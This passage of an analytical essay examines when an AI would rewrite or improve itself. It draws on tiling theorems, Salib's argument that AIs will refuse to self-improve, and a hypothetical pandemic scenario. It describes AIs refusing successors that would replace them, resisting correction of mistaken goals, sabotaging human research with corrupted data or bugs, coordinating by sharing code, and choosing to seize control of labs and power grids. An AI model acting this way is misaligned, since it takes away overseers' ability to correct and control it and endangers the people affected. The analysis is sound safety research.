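In the simplest result, the AI chooses its whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. The result assumes a fair world, where outcomes depend on what the AI does and not on how its code arrives at it. The world would not be fair if, for example, regulators switched off any AI that runs unapproved code. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behavior without it. In a fair world the two have equal value, so the AI never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this AI has already settled what to do in every situation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

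A more realistic AI decides one response at a time, and it can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose it will choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red the other time, red is the better choice, so it may press red both times and get only $5. It would then have a good reason to modify itself, so any tiling result for this kind of AI has to assume that such traps don't occur.

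Demski and colleagues' most developed theorem makes five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite changes the response to one observation and cannot force further rewrites |
| Fine-grained fairness | A rewrite is worth the same as a pretended rewrite by an AI that would respond in the new way anyway |
| Action coordination | The later response that looks best alone is also best in combination with the AI's best present action |
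| Knowledge of its own procedure | The AI is certain that its later self will use the same decision rule |
| Faith in its later choice | The AI values "whatever my later self finds best" at least as highly as the best response it could name now |

If the AI rewrites itself, it forces its later self to respond in a particular way. It expects that its later self would choose a response at least as good without the rewrite, so it gains nothing by rewriting. The AI reaches this conclusion without knowing what its later self will choose, as the Vingean principle requires.

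The fifth assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their results as mathematical sketches and the limits on self-modification as severe. They hope to relax those limits but expect some to remain for AIs that learn, because an AI cannot observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in a finite time.

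These theorems are more useful for keeping a safeguard than for approving an upgrade. An AI that meets their assumptions has no reason to delete its safety module or to become better at biology. The rewrite in the pandemic example changes many responses at once, and is worth making only because the current AI's later choices would not be good enough.

Demski prefers to prove things about a whole design rather than about each action. He also thinks expected value describes an agent's choices better than a search for proofs does. He wants to make the assumptions as reasonable as possible, then examine what happens when they are only roughly true.

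### Why a capable AI might refuse to improve itself

An AI that does not trust its successor may decline to build it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to. People fear a more capable AI because it might have different goals and remove whatever stood in its way, and an AI considering building a more capable successor faces the same danger. Most accounts of AI risk instead assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

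Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and wants to create a better version of itself. It could copy its objective function, the formula that scored it during training, into the new AI. But if the formula credits each AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, the new AI would compete with the original for steel and be more capable.

The two AIs could instead share a single reward formula, or the first AI could retrain itself to become the second. This may not work either, because training can instil a goal that only correlates with the reward. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal because bending earned it points. The second, trained on the same formula, may discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting. The second AI would then be an improvement by the formula's standard but a disaster by the first AI's own goals.

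Researchers have seen trained systems acquire goals in this way. Salib describes one that learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When the researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. An AI cannot simply copy such learned goals into its successor, because they are spread over billions of parameters in a form nobody can yet read.

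Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger of self-improvement, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib expects them to come in that order, because he thinks that recognising the danger is part of both other tasks and that aligned improvements are only a small share of all possible ones. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

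An AI might also learn to align its successors before it noticed any danger, and then improve itself without pausing. Salib replies that this would be likely only if alignment were easy, in which case people would probably solve it too.

Current systems show little sign of such reluctance. *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, November 2025) raised a question close to Salib's, and one participant replied that earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT had already helped create the current ones. Another said that an AI agent asked to speed up a piece of code will normally do it without checking whether the code might train a competitor. The same participant added that if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a more capable successor, the hundredth will build it. Salib's argument fits an AI that plans around stable goals, like Everitt and colleagues'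 realistic agent, better than it fits current systems.

Salib responds to the problem of the hundredth AI by suggesting that AIs could cooperate more easily than people, for instance by showing one another their code. He suggests that they might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, which he thinks might save people from building something fatal. But in a pandemic, an AI that sabotaged research could keep people from building the system they needed.

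### Improvements that need not create a rival

Several readers of a shorter version of Salib's paper objected that an AI can become more capable without putting a new mind in charge. It could run more copies of itself, move to faster hardware, improve its model of the world, or train narrow systems as tools. One reader said that if they were an uploaded mind, they would happily accept faster processors but would hesitate to change their core algorithms. Safe improvements like these might also make the AI clever enough to check the riskier ones.

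Salib doubts that copies are safe. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so its learned goal may be to maximise the metal that *it* bends, and a copy with that goal would compete with it. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members want. One reader suggested deleting every copy once it had finished its task and forbidding copies of copies, which would leave little time for goals to diverge.

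The danger of rivalry depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is for humanity to survive, no matter who saves it, the AI loses nothing if a copy finds the vaccine first. But its designers would have to show that training had produced this goal and not the goal of being the one who saves people.

Salib treats faster hardware as a limited and fairly low-risk improvement. To get it, the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. He adds that a mind running at a very different speed could develop new priorities, because it would face different opportunities and find the slow physical world awkward to deal with. On the forum, where he posts as petersalib, he agreed that some improvements carry less risk of changing an AI's goals, but thought those improvements were less likely to transform its abilities.

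Another reader proposed making changes in small steps and keeping backups. Salib answered that if a change altered the AI's goals, the new version would want to keep its new goals and so would not restore the old ones. This objection is good if the new version controls the backups, but weaker if people or an unchanged copy of the AI control them.

These replies narrow Salib's conclusion but don't refute it. More copies and faster computers could greatly speed up a vaccine search that the AI already knows how to run. They would help less if the AI lacked an idea that only a different kind of mind would have.

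### Refusing the rewrite that would help

The blocking objection can therefore return even without a constraint. In the pandemic example, the rewrite leaves 3% of outside risk, the defence adds about 1%, and the rewrite itself adds about 1%. Suppose the AI is persuaded by Salib's argument and puts the danger of the rewrite at 10% instead of 1%. The total risk with the rewrite is then 14%, so the AI chooses DEFEND, which has a total risk of 9%. It refuses the rewrite whenever it puts the rewrite's danger above 5%.

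If the AI is right, refusing is the correct decision. If the true figure is 1%, refusing leaves humanity with a 9% risk instead of 5%. That is still much better than the 20% risk under a strict constraint, because the AI keeps using its existing abilities.

An AI that cares more about the outcome than about itself may accept a lot of danger. One reader of Salib's argument would get a risky brain implant, for the sake of family and humanity, if it might help make AI safe. An AI with selfish goals might turn down a successor that would certainly stop the pandemic, because that successor would then replace it.

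A further objection is that this caution would hold back AIs with good values more than others. One reader argued that a simple goal, such as making paper clips, is easier to pass on intact than a full set of human values. If so, the AI that people most want to improve would be the most likely to refuse to modify itself, while one that cared only about paper clips would go ahead. A second reader doubted that complexity matters much, since the hard part is getting a successor to hold any chosen goal at all. Neither offered evidence.

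### Wrong goals and underestimated risks

Without a constraint, nothing stops an AI with the wrong goals from choosing SEIZE CONTROL, and a small omission from its goals may be enough to make it do so. Suppose that 15 of the 18 percentage points of risk in SEIZE CONTROL come from outcomes in which people survive but never regain control of their future, and that the 5% risk under REWRITE, THEN DEFEND is entirely a risk of extinction. If the designers told the AI to minimise the chance of extinction but forgot about the loss of control, it would put the risk of SEIZE CONTROL at 3% and choose it.

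If this AI were also realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, it would keep the mistaken goal each time it rewrote itself and resist attempts to correct it. A rule against taking over laboratories and power grids could have stopped the AI even though its designers had got the goal wrong.

Errors in the AI's risk estimates are dangerous even when its goals are right. An AI that picks the option with the lowest estimated risk tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated, because underestimating an option's risk makes that option look safer.

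Suppose the AI correctly estimates the risk of REWRITE, THEN DEFEND at 5%. It also thinks up some drastic plans, each with a true risk of 18%. For each drastic plan, independently, there is a 5% chance that it estimates the risk at 4%, and otherwise it estimates about 18.7%. These estimates average 18%, so the AI has no general tendency to underestimate risk. But it chooses a drastic plan whenever it estimates the risk of at least one of them at 4%.

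| Drastic plans considered | Chance that at least one looks safer than the rewrite | Average true risk of the AI's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 10.2% |
| 50 | 92% | 17.0% |

In every row, the AI believes that its choice carries a risk of 5% or less. The problem gets worse as the AI becomes more inventive, unless its estimates also improve. The same thing happens when an AI chooses among many possible successors, since a successor may look safest only because the AI's checks missed its flaws.

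A second estimate helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. If the AI accepted a drastic plan only when both estimates came out at 4%, the average risk with fifty plans would fall from 17.0% to about 6.5%. But an AI that makes both estimates with the same model of the world will probably make the same error in both.

The AI could also allow for its own errors. If it knew that drastic plans nearly always carry a risk of about 18%, it would treat a 4% estimate as probably wrong. But it would need good evidence for the 18% figure, and no one has a record of past attempts to seize control of the world's laboratories to calculate it from.

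Tiling would not remove the error either. The fifth assumption in Demski and colleagues' theorem allows an AI to overestimate how good its later choices will be, so an AI that habitually picks actions whose risks it underestimates could satisfy the assumption and see no reason to change. Removing the constraint lets the AI attempt the rescue, but the difficulty is then getting its goals and estimates right.
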